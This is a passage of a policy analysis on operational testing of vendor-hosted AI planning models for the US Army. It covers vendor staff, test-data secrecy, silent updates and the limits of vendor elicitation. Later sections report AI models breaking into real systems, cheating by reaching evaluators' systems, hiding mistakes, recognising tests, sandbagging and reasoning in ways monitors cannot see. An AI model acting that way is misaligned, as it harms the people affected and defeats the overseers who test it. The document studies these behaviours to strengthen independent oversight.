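In most cases the dispute has no practical effect, because a vendor that will host the model in combat can rely on the exception. It matters when the vendor will host the model only for the test. Suppose the Army plans to run the model on its own trucks in a war, but the trucks are late and the program office borrows the vendor's data centre. The exception does not cover the vendor's engineers, so the office would have to argue that hosting is not part of the conduct of the test. Accepting that argument would repeat the problem with the F/A-18,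 when the contractor's maintenance hid how the Navy's own would perform. The test would measure the vendor's skill at running servers, and Congress would learn nothing about the Army's. The better reading is that the initial operational test has to wait until the trucks are available.

### Cloud companies among the trained operators

A vendor that hosts its own model could argue that an operational test must include it because it is a cloud service provider. Paragraph 3.3.b of the Department of Defense instruction requires the test to evaluate the system with trained operators, "including cyber defenders", where these apply. It gives cloud service providers as an example of cyber defenders, along with cybersecurity companies and the military's own network defenders.

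The passage does support including a host's security staff. If they would defend the brigade's servers against a cyber attack in combat, a test without them would make the system look more vulnerable than it is. But the passage mentions cloud companies only as defenders, which is a different job from improving the model's answers. The next paragraph of the instruction limits the contractor's employees to their planned role and makes no exception for defenders. Read together, the two paragraphs let the vendor's security team defend the servers as it would in service, but not double its night shift for a mock attack it knows is coming.

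A separate cloud company that rents computing power to the Army for many purposes is probably not "the contractor for the system being tested", so the ban would not apply to its staff. If the cloud company instead sells the Army the finished planning service with the vendor's model inside, its staff can take part in the test only if they have a planned role in combat, and the vendor becomes a supplier that the ban may not reach. This arrangement is realistic, since Claude Gov came to the Pentagon through partner platforms.

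### Keeping the test questions from the vendor

AI testers have a further reason to limit the developer's involvement, because a model can do well on questions used in its development but poorly on new ones. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI therefore separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The fourth set, the independent test data, must have no items in common with the others, and the testers may not share it with the developer. A trusted agent appointed by the program manager helps the testers choose and withhold this data.

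The manual's reason for secrecy applies to generative AI, although the manual itself does not. Secrecy is difficult with a hosted model because the model can answer a question only if the question reaches the server in a form the model can process. Encryption that protects the question from eavesdroppers in transit does not ordinarily protect it from the host.

If the manual did apply, testers would have to decide whether sending a question to the vendor's server counts as "sharing" it. Forbidding testers from giving the questions to the model's developers, and treating the server as a risk to control, would be more workable than a strict reading that counts sending as sharing. The strict reading would prevent anyone from testing a vendor-hosted model with independent data, which is more than the purpose of these data requires. According to the manual's glossary, they measure how the model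 handles material that was not in its training data, and a question sent after training has finished can still do that.

During the test, an engineer at the vendor could read the officers' exchanges with the model and act on them. If the officers keep asking about river crossings, the engineer could add advice on bridges to the model's standing instructions before the next morning's exercise. After the test, the vendor could train its next model on the officers' questions, perhaps unintentionally, because they had been stored with other customer data. The first test's result would still be sound, but testing the next model on the same questions would not give a sound result.

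A field test partly protects the questions from leaking beforehand, because the officers write many of them as the mock battle develops. The testers can also keep the answer key and the pass mark on their own computers. But if they use the vendor's hosted model as the grader, they send the vendor the marking instructions along with the answers.

### Technical remedies

The most direct remedy is to run the model where the vendor cannot observe the test. The Pentagon could test Claude Gov, a leading model, without Anthropic seeing the prompts or the risk scores. But the vendor has to agree to put its weights on someone else's machines, and OpenAI's arrangement depends on safeguards that OpenAI operates. OpenAI also says it can independently check under this arrangement that nobody crosses its limits on use, which suggests that the company receives some information about use. Even when the vendor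 cannot observe the test, the cloud company may be able to read the prompts, and it may sell models too.

Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. This could protect the test questions from a cloud company's staff. It is less useful against a vendor that wrote the software handling the questions, because that software could copy them out. The testers would have to inspect the software and then confirm that the server was running the version they inspected.

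Testers can also treat each question as secret only until its first use. Suppose they write 600 planning problems and divide them at random into three sets of 200. They use the first set in the main test. When the vendor supplies a new model, they run the first set again along with the second. If the model solves 170 of the old problems (85%) but only 140 of the new ones (70%), the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The testers should suspect that the old problems have reached the vendor's training data, and should rely on the score from the new set. However, each round uses up a set, and experienced officers need a long time to write good military planning problems.

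### Contract terms

A contract can forbid the vendor to train on the test questions, limit the staff who may read them and require a log entry every time someone reads them. It can also separate the engineers who run the servers from those who develop the model. Access to the vendor's training data and computing environment, which the Department of Defense manual recommends for other kinds of AI, would help the testers check whether the vendor had complied.

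Such checks have limits. A search of the training data might find an exact copy of a question but miss a reworded one among trillions of words. An engineer repairing a fault often needs to see the prompt that caused it, and cannot forget it afterwards.

If the vendor deletes everything as promised, the testers may lose logs they need to learn how long each answer took or whether a filter changed it. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a test is incomplete if required data are lost or never collected, unless the test director waives the requirement. The contract should require the vendor to give the Army the logs before deleting its own copy.

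Secrecy can also make the test less realistic. If the vendor's staff will, during combat, review suspicious prompts and block some, a test that excludes those staff will not show how often they interrupt the brigade's work. The Army could split the test in two, putting the secret planning problems to a copy of the model that the vendor cannot access and running the field exercise on the vendor's normal service with its normal staff. The vendor would have to supply the copy, and the testers would have to confirm that it was the same model, with the same safeguards, as the one the brigade used.

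## When the vendor updates the model during or after the test

Suppose the brigade's test lasts two weeks, and on the tenth day the vendor replaces the planning model with a newer one. The screen and product name stay the same. The test director then has to tell Congress whether the system works, even though the brigade may never use the first model again.

### What the test director judges

Under section 4171(b) of the U.S. Code, the director's finding on effectiveness and suitability concerns "the items or components actually tested". When Congress rewrote the paragraph in 2006, it kept those words and let the director add information about the items' capabilities, but only "based on the testing conducted". The finding therefore doesn't extend to a model delivered after the test.

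The production rule in subsection (a) is looser, because section 4171 does not require the program to repeat its initial operational test when an item changes. If the manufacturer fitted a new transmitter to the radar after that test, the Army could still begin full production, and Congress would have a finding about the radar with its old transmitter.

The item is harder to define when the model is hosted. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the changes a provider can make to a running service. The provider can train the model further or store the weights at lower precision. It can also keep the weights the same and change the standing instructions, the filters, the tools, or the routing, which decides which model answers a request. The service can keep the same name throughout. DeepSeek's release notes show ten releases of "deepseek-chat" in 19 months.

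A finding about a product name could therefore cover several different models. The tested item is best defined as the whole configuration that produced the answers, including the software around the model. A definition based only on the model's weights would be too narrow, because a new filter could block half the brigade's questions about artillery without changing the weights.

Under a strict reading of that definition, correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions would create a new item, and the director could hardly ever report on the model in current use. A workable rule would treat two configurations as the same item if the difference between them could not plausibly affect the results. That is difficult to show for changes to the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a model further on one subject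 can change its answers on others.

The testers also have to know which configuration they tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public services of nine model providers. All offered versioned names, but only Anthropic named a fixed version in its safety evaluation, and some of that evaluation's figures came from other internal versions. None of the providers gave outsiders a way to check that they were using the model described in the published evaluation. One person scored the providers, though a co-author audited the evidence. The survey also covered only public disclosures, and the Army could negotiate for more.

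Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's files that changes if the files do. Testers who recorded the code could later confirm that they were using the same files, if they trusted the host to report it honestly. They would need similar codes for any filters or routing outside those files.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

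The Department of Defense instruction defines the software in an initial operational test partly by its "product roadmap", the plan for future versions. This reference makes more sense as a reason to test the upgrade process, for example by checking whether staff can keep working during an upgrade and whether anyone tells them what has changed. It does not make the test cover every version on the roadmap, as a vendor might argue, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and an instruction cannot widen the statute's finding.

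Before the test, a readiness review must cover configuration management, and the testers must confirm that the system is configured as required. During the test, the rules on departing from an approved plan apply to a model update, as they do to extra staff at the vendor's data centre. The test lead must record and sign each revision. If the director's on-site representatives can't be reached, the lead may go ahead and inform the director as soon as possible.

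These rules control updates only if the plan specifies the model. If the plan refers only to "the vendor's planning service", a new model on the tenth day arguably doesn't depart from it. A careful plan would list the version, standing instructions, filters and tools, and the contract would require the vendor to give notice before changing any of them. The contract matters even more for programs on the section 218 pathway, because the director cannot insist on a plan for them.

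A model modified after the initial test would need follow-on testing, and the instruction also provides for follow-on testing when performance declines. The program manager and the testers must develop criteria that trigger a check for drift, a gradual change in performance. The criteria should preferably be quantifiable, and the examples given are the passage of time and a change of mission. The instruction does not mention a new model version, but its examples are not a complete list.

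The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024), which covers software, goes further by calling for testing with realistic missions for each software release, and for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something. Testers must also check that the unit can return to the previous version. Unlike the department's manual on AI, it does not exclude generative AI. However, a vendor may not consider a routine change, such as adjusting a filter, to be a release.

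### Whether an update counts as maintenance

The combat-role exception covers maintenance, which the statute does not define. For a radar, the word suggests keeping the equipment in its original condition, but software companies commonly use it for improvements too. An update could also count as support, since the Pentagon's instruction lists system upgrades as part of life cycle support.

A completely new model is hard to fit under either word. If the manufacturer had replaced the whole radar with next year's version on the tenth day, few people would call it maintenance. But the exception exists to make the test resemble combat, and units in combat may get new models this way. That purpose favours allowing the replacement, but only if the Pentagon plans for the vendor to make the same kind of change, at the same pace, for units that are fighting.

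A scheduled update meets that condition if deployed brigades would receive it on the same day, but not if the Army plans to freeze the model during combat operations. Even with a lawful update, the test results come from two different models. Suppose the brigade works through 20 planning problems a day. The old model solves 190 of 200 (95%) in the first ten days, and the new one solves 68 of 80 (85%) in the last four. The combined figure of 92% doesn't accurately describe either model. The testers should report the two results separately, or finish the main exercise on one version and then test the update in a shorter one.

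A fix that the vendor makes because the test exposed a fault is much harder to defend. Suppose the model keeps misreading map coordinates, and the vendor's engineers rewrite its system prompt overnight. The exception covers this work only if a brigade in combat would get an equally quick repair. Otherwise, the engineers are doing developmental work during an operational test. Under the instruction, program offices are expected to allow time to correct faults and to verify the corrections before testing continues. Failures from before the fix still count against the version that produced them. The testers should try the repaired version on new problems, since the fix may work only on the examples the engineers saw.

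According to the software manual, testers should seek contract terms that require the contractor to report its own tests showing that a fix worked, but the testers still need to check the fix themselves.

A silent change does not easily fit the exception, because the Secretary cannot plan for a particular change that the Pentagon does not know about. A vendor might argue that the plan is the general discretion its contract gives it over the model or its safeguards, as OpenAI's agreement does over its safety stack. But the exception applies only "to the extent" of the plan, and a plan to let the vendor do whatever it likes sets no extent. The vendor's argument is stronger for routine adjustments that reach every customer at once, because a brigade in combat would get those too. Even then, the testers would not know which configuration had produced their results.

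Unannounced changes can happen even when they are not company policy. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions reached users of xAI's model Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Testers can look for unannounced changes from outside the vendor's systems. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms. The values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they repeat the request, average the results and compare the averages from two periods. They then repeatedly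 shuffle the results between the two periods to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only one step of further training. They scored each method by how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for one that compares longer written answers and 0.878 for one that uses a set of algebra questions. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year with their method, compared with $146 and $332 for the others. The five models were far smaller than a frontier model, so the accuracy may not be exactly the same on one.

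They also checked 189 public model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. They found no changes in 19 OpenAI services. They had no independent record of the changes. They also set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed smaller changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

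For the brigade, the method has two main weaknesses. Only 23% of the services reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary figures, so the Army might have to require them in the contract. Sending the letter "x" would also probably not reveal a new filter on questions about artillery, or a router that sends only difficult questions to a different model. Testers could add military questions to the check, but a vendor that recognised the checks could answer them with the old model.

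Other methods need less access. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of a model's writing from different dates, using features as simple as word counts and the share of long words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also assumes no special access, and focuses on limiting the tokens used in repeated checks. An alarm from any of these methods shows that something has changed, but not whether the brigade's plans will be better or worse.

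### How fast the Pentagon wants new models

In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy memorandum that makes frequent model updates likely. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the memorandum calls for "AI model parity", meaning arrangements with vendors that enable the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a requirement to deploy them in that time. The law firm's version leaves a program manager more room to wait for test results.

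In either version, there is pressure to move quickly. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying "Speed wins; speed dominates". The department's chief AI office was to define measures of how quickly leading projects deploy AI and report on them at least monthly. The memorandum can change the Pentagon's own testing rules, but not section 4171.

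### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old model solves 95% of the brigade's planning problems and the new one only 92%. The fall sounds small, but it means eight failures in every 100 problems instead of five. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting it (the test's power), and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of trials they need for each version is approximately:

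n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. With the two success rates filled in:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,060

At 20 problems a day, the brigade would need 53 days for each version. If the vendor updates the model every four weeks, the testers can run only 560 trials before the next version arrives, and their chance of detecting the fall drops to about 53%. To finish within the 30 days in the Pentagon's policy, the brigade would have to work through about 35 problems a day, which would leave no time for analysis. The trials must also be independent, so 20 questions about the same river crossing don't count as 20 trials.

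Smaller losses are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 8,200 trials of each version. Five updates that each lowered the rate by one percentage point would bring it down to 90%, and testers who compared each version only with the one before would probably miss every drop. They should also compare each new version with the one in the original test, because detecting a five-point fall takes only about 430 trials of each. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If testers check 13 updates a year, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is about 49% even if no update makes any difference.

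Testers can reduce the number of problems they need by giving both versions the same ones. If the new model alone fails 5% of the problems and the old model alone fails 2%, about 610 problems are enough. This works best in a laboratory, where software can run all the problems quickly. A laboratory comparison without officers is not an operational test, but officers cannot approach a problem afresh once they have solved it.

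A full field test of every update is therefore unrealistic, so the trigger criteria have to determine which updates get one. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change beyond a set threshold, updated documentation when its behaviour drifts, and a logged notice when the provider changes a component such as a filter. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to the questions used to check them. Even a notice would help the brigade, because the testers would know when to run the laboratory comparison.

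If the new version is worse, the brigade may not be able to go back to the old one. Anthropic withdrew its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service on 20 April 2026, though Amazon's cloud listed it until 10 September. An Army contract could require the vendor to keep the tested version running until the testers have finished evaluating its replacement.

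## When only the vendor can bring out what the model can do

Even if the vendor never changes the model, its score depends on who is using it. Suppose the brigade's officers take the Army's training course and then give the model 200 planning tasks, and it succeeds on 80 of them (40%). The vendor's engineers, who know how to word the prompts, which map tools to connect and when to make the model check its own work, then try the same tasks, and the model succeeds on 140 (70%). The 40% shows what trained troops will get from the model, while the 70% is a better guide to what the model can do at its best.

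### Which figure the test should report

The initial operational test is meant to show what typical military users will get in combat, and the employee ban suits that purpose. If the engineers will not support units in combat, the reported score should be 40%. A score of 70% would lead Congress to expect 140 good plans in every 200, when the brigade would produce 80. If the Army plans to send engineers with every brigade, the combat-role exception lets them take part in the test, and the reported score should be 70%.

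The Army might also plan to have engineers on duty for only one of the brigade's three daily shifts. If the tasks are spread evenly over the day, the brigade can expect a success rate of (40 + 40 + 70) ÷ 3, or 50%. The engineers may then work at most one shift in three during the test.

The gap between 40% and 70% is worth knowing even if the engineers won't deploy with the brigade, because the vendor can build some of their knowledge into the product. For example, it could supply tested prompt templates, connect the right map tools and improve the training course. If the officers then reached 60%, that would be the right figure to report, because the brigade would have the same help in a war. Only the remaining ten points would require an engineer in the room. The employee ban probably allows the vendor to make all these improvements to the product and training.

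A low score may also reflect the tools more than the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 thought so. But the teams reported significant operational problems, some caused by the interface and tools. The participants' opinions do not measure what they would have done without the model, but the problems they reported are a reason to find out why the brigade scored 40% before blaming the model.

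### How the vendor's incentive reverses

Testers may also need to know the worst the model could do, because the Pentagon counts safety as part of suitability and because an enemy could plant false documents for the model to read, which a typical user would not do. The hazards include dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

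A vendor gains from strong elicitation of useful skills and from weak elicitation of hazards, so its involvement creates opposite problems:

| What testers look for | What the vendor gains from | Risk if its engineers take part | Risk if they stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful skills | Strong elicitation | The score is higher than troops will achieve | The score misses what better prompts and tools could add |
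| Dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour | Weak elicitation | An interested party decides how hard to search | The testers lack the skill or access to find the fault |

Suppose the model hides its mistakes from the staff in one of every 500 ordinary tasks. Testers would need about 1,500 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, which would take the brigade 75 days at 20 tasks a day. A specialist might guess that time pressure causes the behaviour and write tasks in which it occurs one time in 20. About 60 of those tasks would give the same chance of seeing it, and the brigade could finish them in three days. The vendor's engineers are probably the best people to make that guess, but they can also miss the fault, without cheating, if they stop looking too soon.

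Vendors have reason to look for hazards, because they can lose a contract if a customer discovers a fault. They also sometimes report bad news about themselves. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a document that describes pre-release testing. The company cited greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had behaved badly in cybersecurity tests.

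Among criticisms of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a letter to Congress in which the company blamed such incidents on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration did play a part, but Anthropic gave the explanation that reflected best on the model.

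A military customer may value a model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, but the vendor has to persuade everyone else that criminals cannot use it for the same work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. The general public can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A vendor with such a product might want strong elicitation in tests meant for the military customer and weak elicitation in tests meant to reassure everyone else.

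### What testers can miss without the vendor's help

Safeguards can make a model seem less capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

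Stronger safeguards are welcome, but they make testing harder for anyone without the vendor's cooperation. Outsiders have to spend hours getting around filters that the vendor can switch off. Army testers with less practice than AISI might fail to get around them and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability they are testing for.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, and the cyber safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The test exposed a fault that the safeguards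 might have hidden from testers, but it does not show how often a model with its safeguards on would do the same.

A vendor can also change a model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The company used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, because testers learn little about a model's ability when it refuses the task. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Army testers could not make such a variant unless they had the weights or the vendor offered training as a service.

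Access to a model's reasoning also matters. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but vendors often show customers only a summary. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their best internal models with the raw reasoning, along with other non-public information.

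Detailed records of a model's work can also lower its score by revealing that it cheated. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its capability tests, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss cases. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. In the brigade's exercise, a model might find the umpires' file of enemy positions and use it to produce excellent plans, which testers would count as successes if they saw only the plans.

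Written reasoning is likely to become less informative, though. AISI measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in the base model and predicts that written reasoning will reveal less as models become more capable. The brigade's testers should therefore not rely on a contract that gives them only the written reasoning.

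The vendor also holds records of the model's past behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August 2026, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

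An outside evaluator's involvement thus contributed to the discovery of the fourth case, though the evaluator did not find it. But no outsider could have done the search without the vendor, whose own model did much of the reading.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model can write in its answer or reasoning that the situation looks like a test, or this awareness can show up only in measurements of the model's internal activity.

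In a test reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card's wording leaves the true prevalence of this awareness unclear, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

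Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. In a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider that possibility without acting on it. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

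An example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 test runs, or 2%. If it recognises 430 of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, all 20 failures come from the other 570, so it misbehaves in 3.5% of the runs it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 960, the failures come from only 40 runs, and the rate is 50%. Both calculations assume the worst case, in which the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Recognition may instead change nothing, which would leave the rate at 2%. Testers who don't know the effect cannot rule out either possibility.

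Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the July incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In March, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 had similarly found that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the company's alignment results (METR, 2026).

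Models can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran AISI's test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

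That advice suits the brigade, which would use the same model in exercises and in war. If the model recommends shelling a village and its reasoning mentions that the village is fictional, the testers should still record a failure. A field exercise is better than a laboratory here because real officers and radio traffic give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But the invented place names common in exercises would still reveal the test.

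A model might also hide a skill. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's finding that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to. At that point, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public example of an outsider checking a vendor's search for hazards concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report assessed the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and supported that rating with eight claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely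 and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from misaligned behaviour.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

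Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the Army declared a radar safe because its transmitter was too weak to burn anyone, it would have to check again when a stronger transmitter arrived. METR's judgement likewise applies to the models of mid-July. Anthropic has since released several models that are more capable, and its September system card for Opus 5.5 still cites the August report for the low-risk rating.

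A conclusion based on limited capabilities also depends on good elicitation, since a model can seem harmless because nobody brought out what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges this in the report, listing as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also based its agreement partly on limited capabilities.

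The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they saw more than the public did but less than the company's own staff. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, none of which affected its conclusions.

Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission favoured Anthropic, because someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. This doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the examples to look better. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious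 actors or is commercially sensitive, and an account of how monitoring failed could well be both.

Other METR reviews give some idea of what deeper access adds. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and the company's finding about the models' capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. For the August report, METR received a private version and extensive other data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

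Deeper access made that judgement better informed but no easier for the public to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. They had reason to be cautious, because METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

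The test director has one advantage over METR. The director reports to Congress and need not publish, so a vendor's trade secrets need not keep the evidence from the committees. But the director's right to see records covers the department's records, and much of the evidence about a model's hazards belongs to the vendor. Anthropic chose to give METR the employee-like access that began in October 2026, and METR had no legal right to it.

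### Handing over the vendor's results as data

The employee ban would be much less of a problem if the vendor's engineers could do all their elicitation in developmental testing and then hand over the results. The law allows this, because the ban covers only the initial operational test, and Pentagon policy favours the use of contractor data. The engineers could spend a month bringing out the model's best and worst behaviour, then deliver the prompts, tools and full transcripts. The brigade would then run its field test without the engineers.

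This works well for useful skills. The Army can rerun the engineers' 200 tasks, confirm the 70% and label it as a developmental test result. The vendor has good reason to search hard and share its methods. The main risk is that someone later mistakes the 70% for a prediction of how well troops will do with the model, but the 40% from the field test would correct that mistake.

A vendor's report that it found a hazard is much stronger evidence than a report that it found none. If the vendor reports a prompt that makes the model hide its mistakes, the testers can try the prompt themselves, and they have little reason to suspect a company of inventing faults in its own product. If the engineers looked for a month and found nothing, the model may be safe, the engineers may have looked in the wrong places, or the model may have recognised the tests. The vendor would need to hand over every attempt,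 with the hours and computing power it spent, so that the testers could judge how serious the search had been.

As a further check, someone with the weights could train ten hidden faults into a copy of the model and see how many the engineers find without being told what to look for. If they found only four, their clean report on the real model would deserve little confidence. A good result would be less conclusive, because artificial faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

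Some evidence about misalignment never appears in a test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer must be able to make about whether a model would subvert its control. One is that training did not reward subversion, and another is that the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally. Both concern events inside the company, possibly before the Army was a customer. Apollo argues that outsiders need lasting and deep access to check such claims. Its business is evaluating models, so it would gain from that arrangement, but a two-week field test probably could not verify either claim.

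The Army would also have trouble deciding how much of this evidence is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has simply learned in training to game them. A vendor that hands over its data will usually hand over its own scoring too, which again raises the problem of vendor-written criteria.

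Confining the vendor to developmental testing also leaves no one to investigate a hazard that first appears in the field. Suppose that on the sixth day the model gives two officers different casualty figures and its log contains no explanation. As with the radar's burnt-out transmitter, the testers can send the evidence to the vendor, whose engineers can try to reproduce the fault on a separate copy. The engineers would need a planned combat role to take over the brigade's own system and look for the cause there.

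The testers do not have to wait for the vendor either. The employee ban applies only to the contractor's staff, so a government team could play the enemy during the exercise and try to make the model fail. The officers would remain the typical users, and the testers would report the team's results separately from the 40%. The team would search harder for failures than the vendor's staff have reason to, but it would know the model less well. The vendor's developmental data could partly make up for this by showing which attacks had come closest to working.

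All this assumes that developmental and operational testing are separate. Programs on the section 218 pathway combine them, and only the Pentagon's rule limits the vendor's staff there. A program office could avoid that rule by describing almost any session with engineers in the room as developmental. If it then combined the results, with half the tasks from sessions with a 40% success rate and half from sessions with a 70% rate, it could report 55%, a rate no unit would get with or without the engineers. To prevent this, the data strategy that section 218 requires would have to record who operated the model in each session.

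## Ways to keep the test independent

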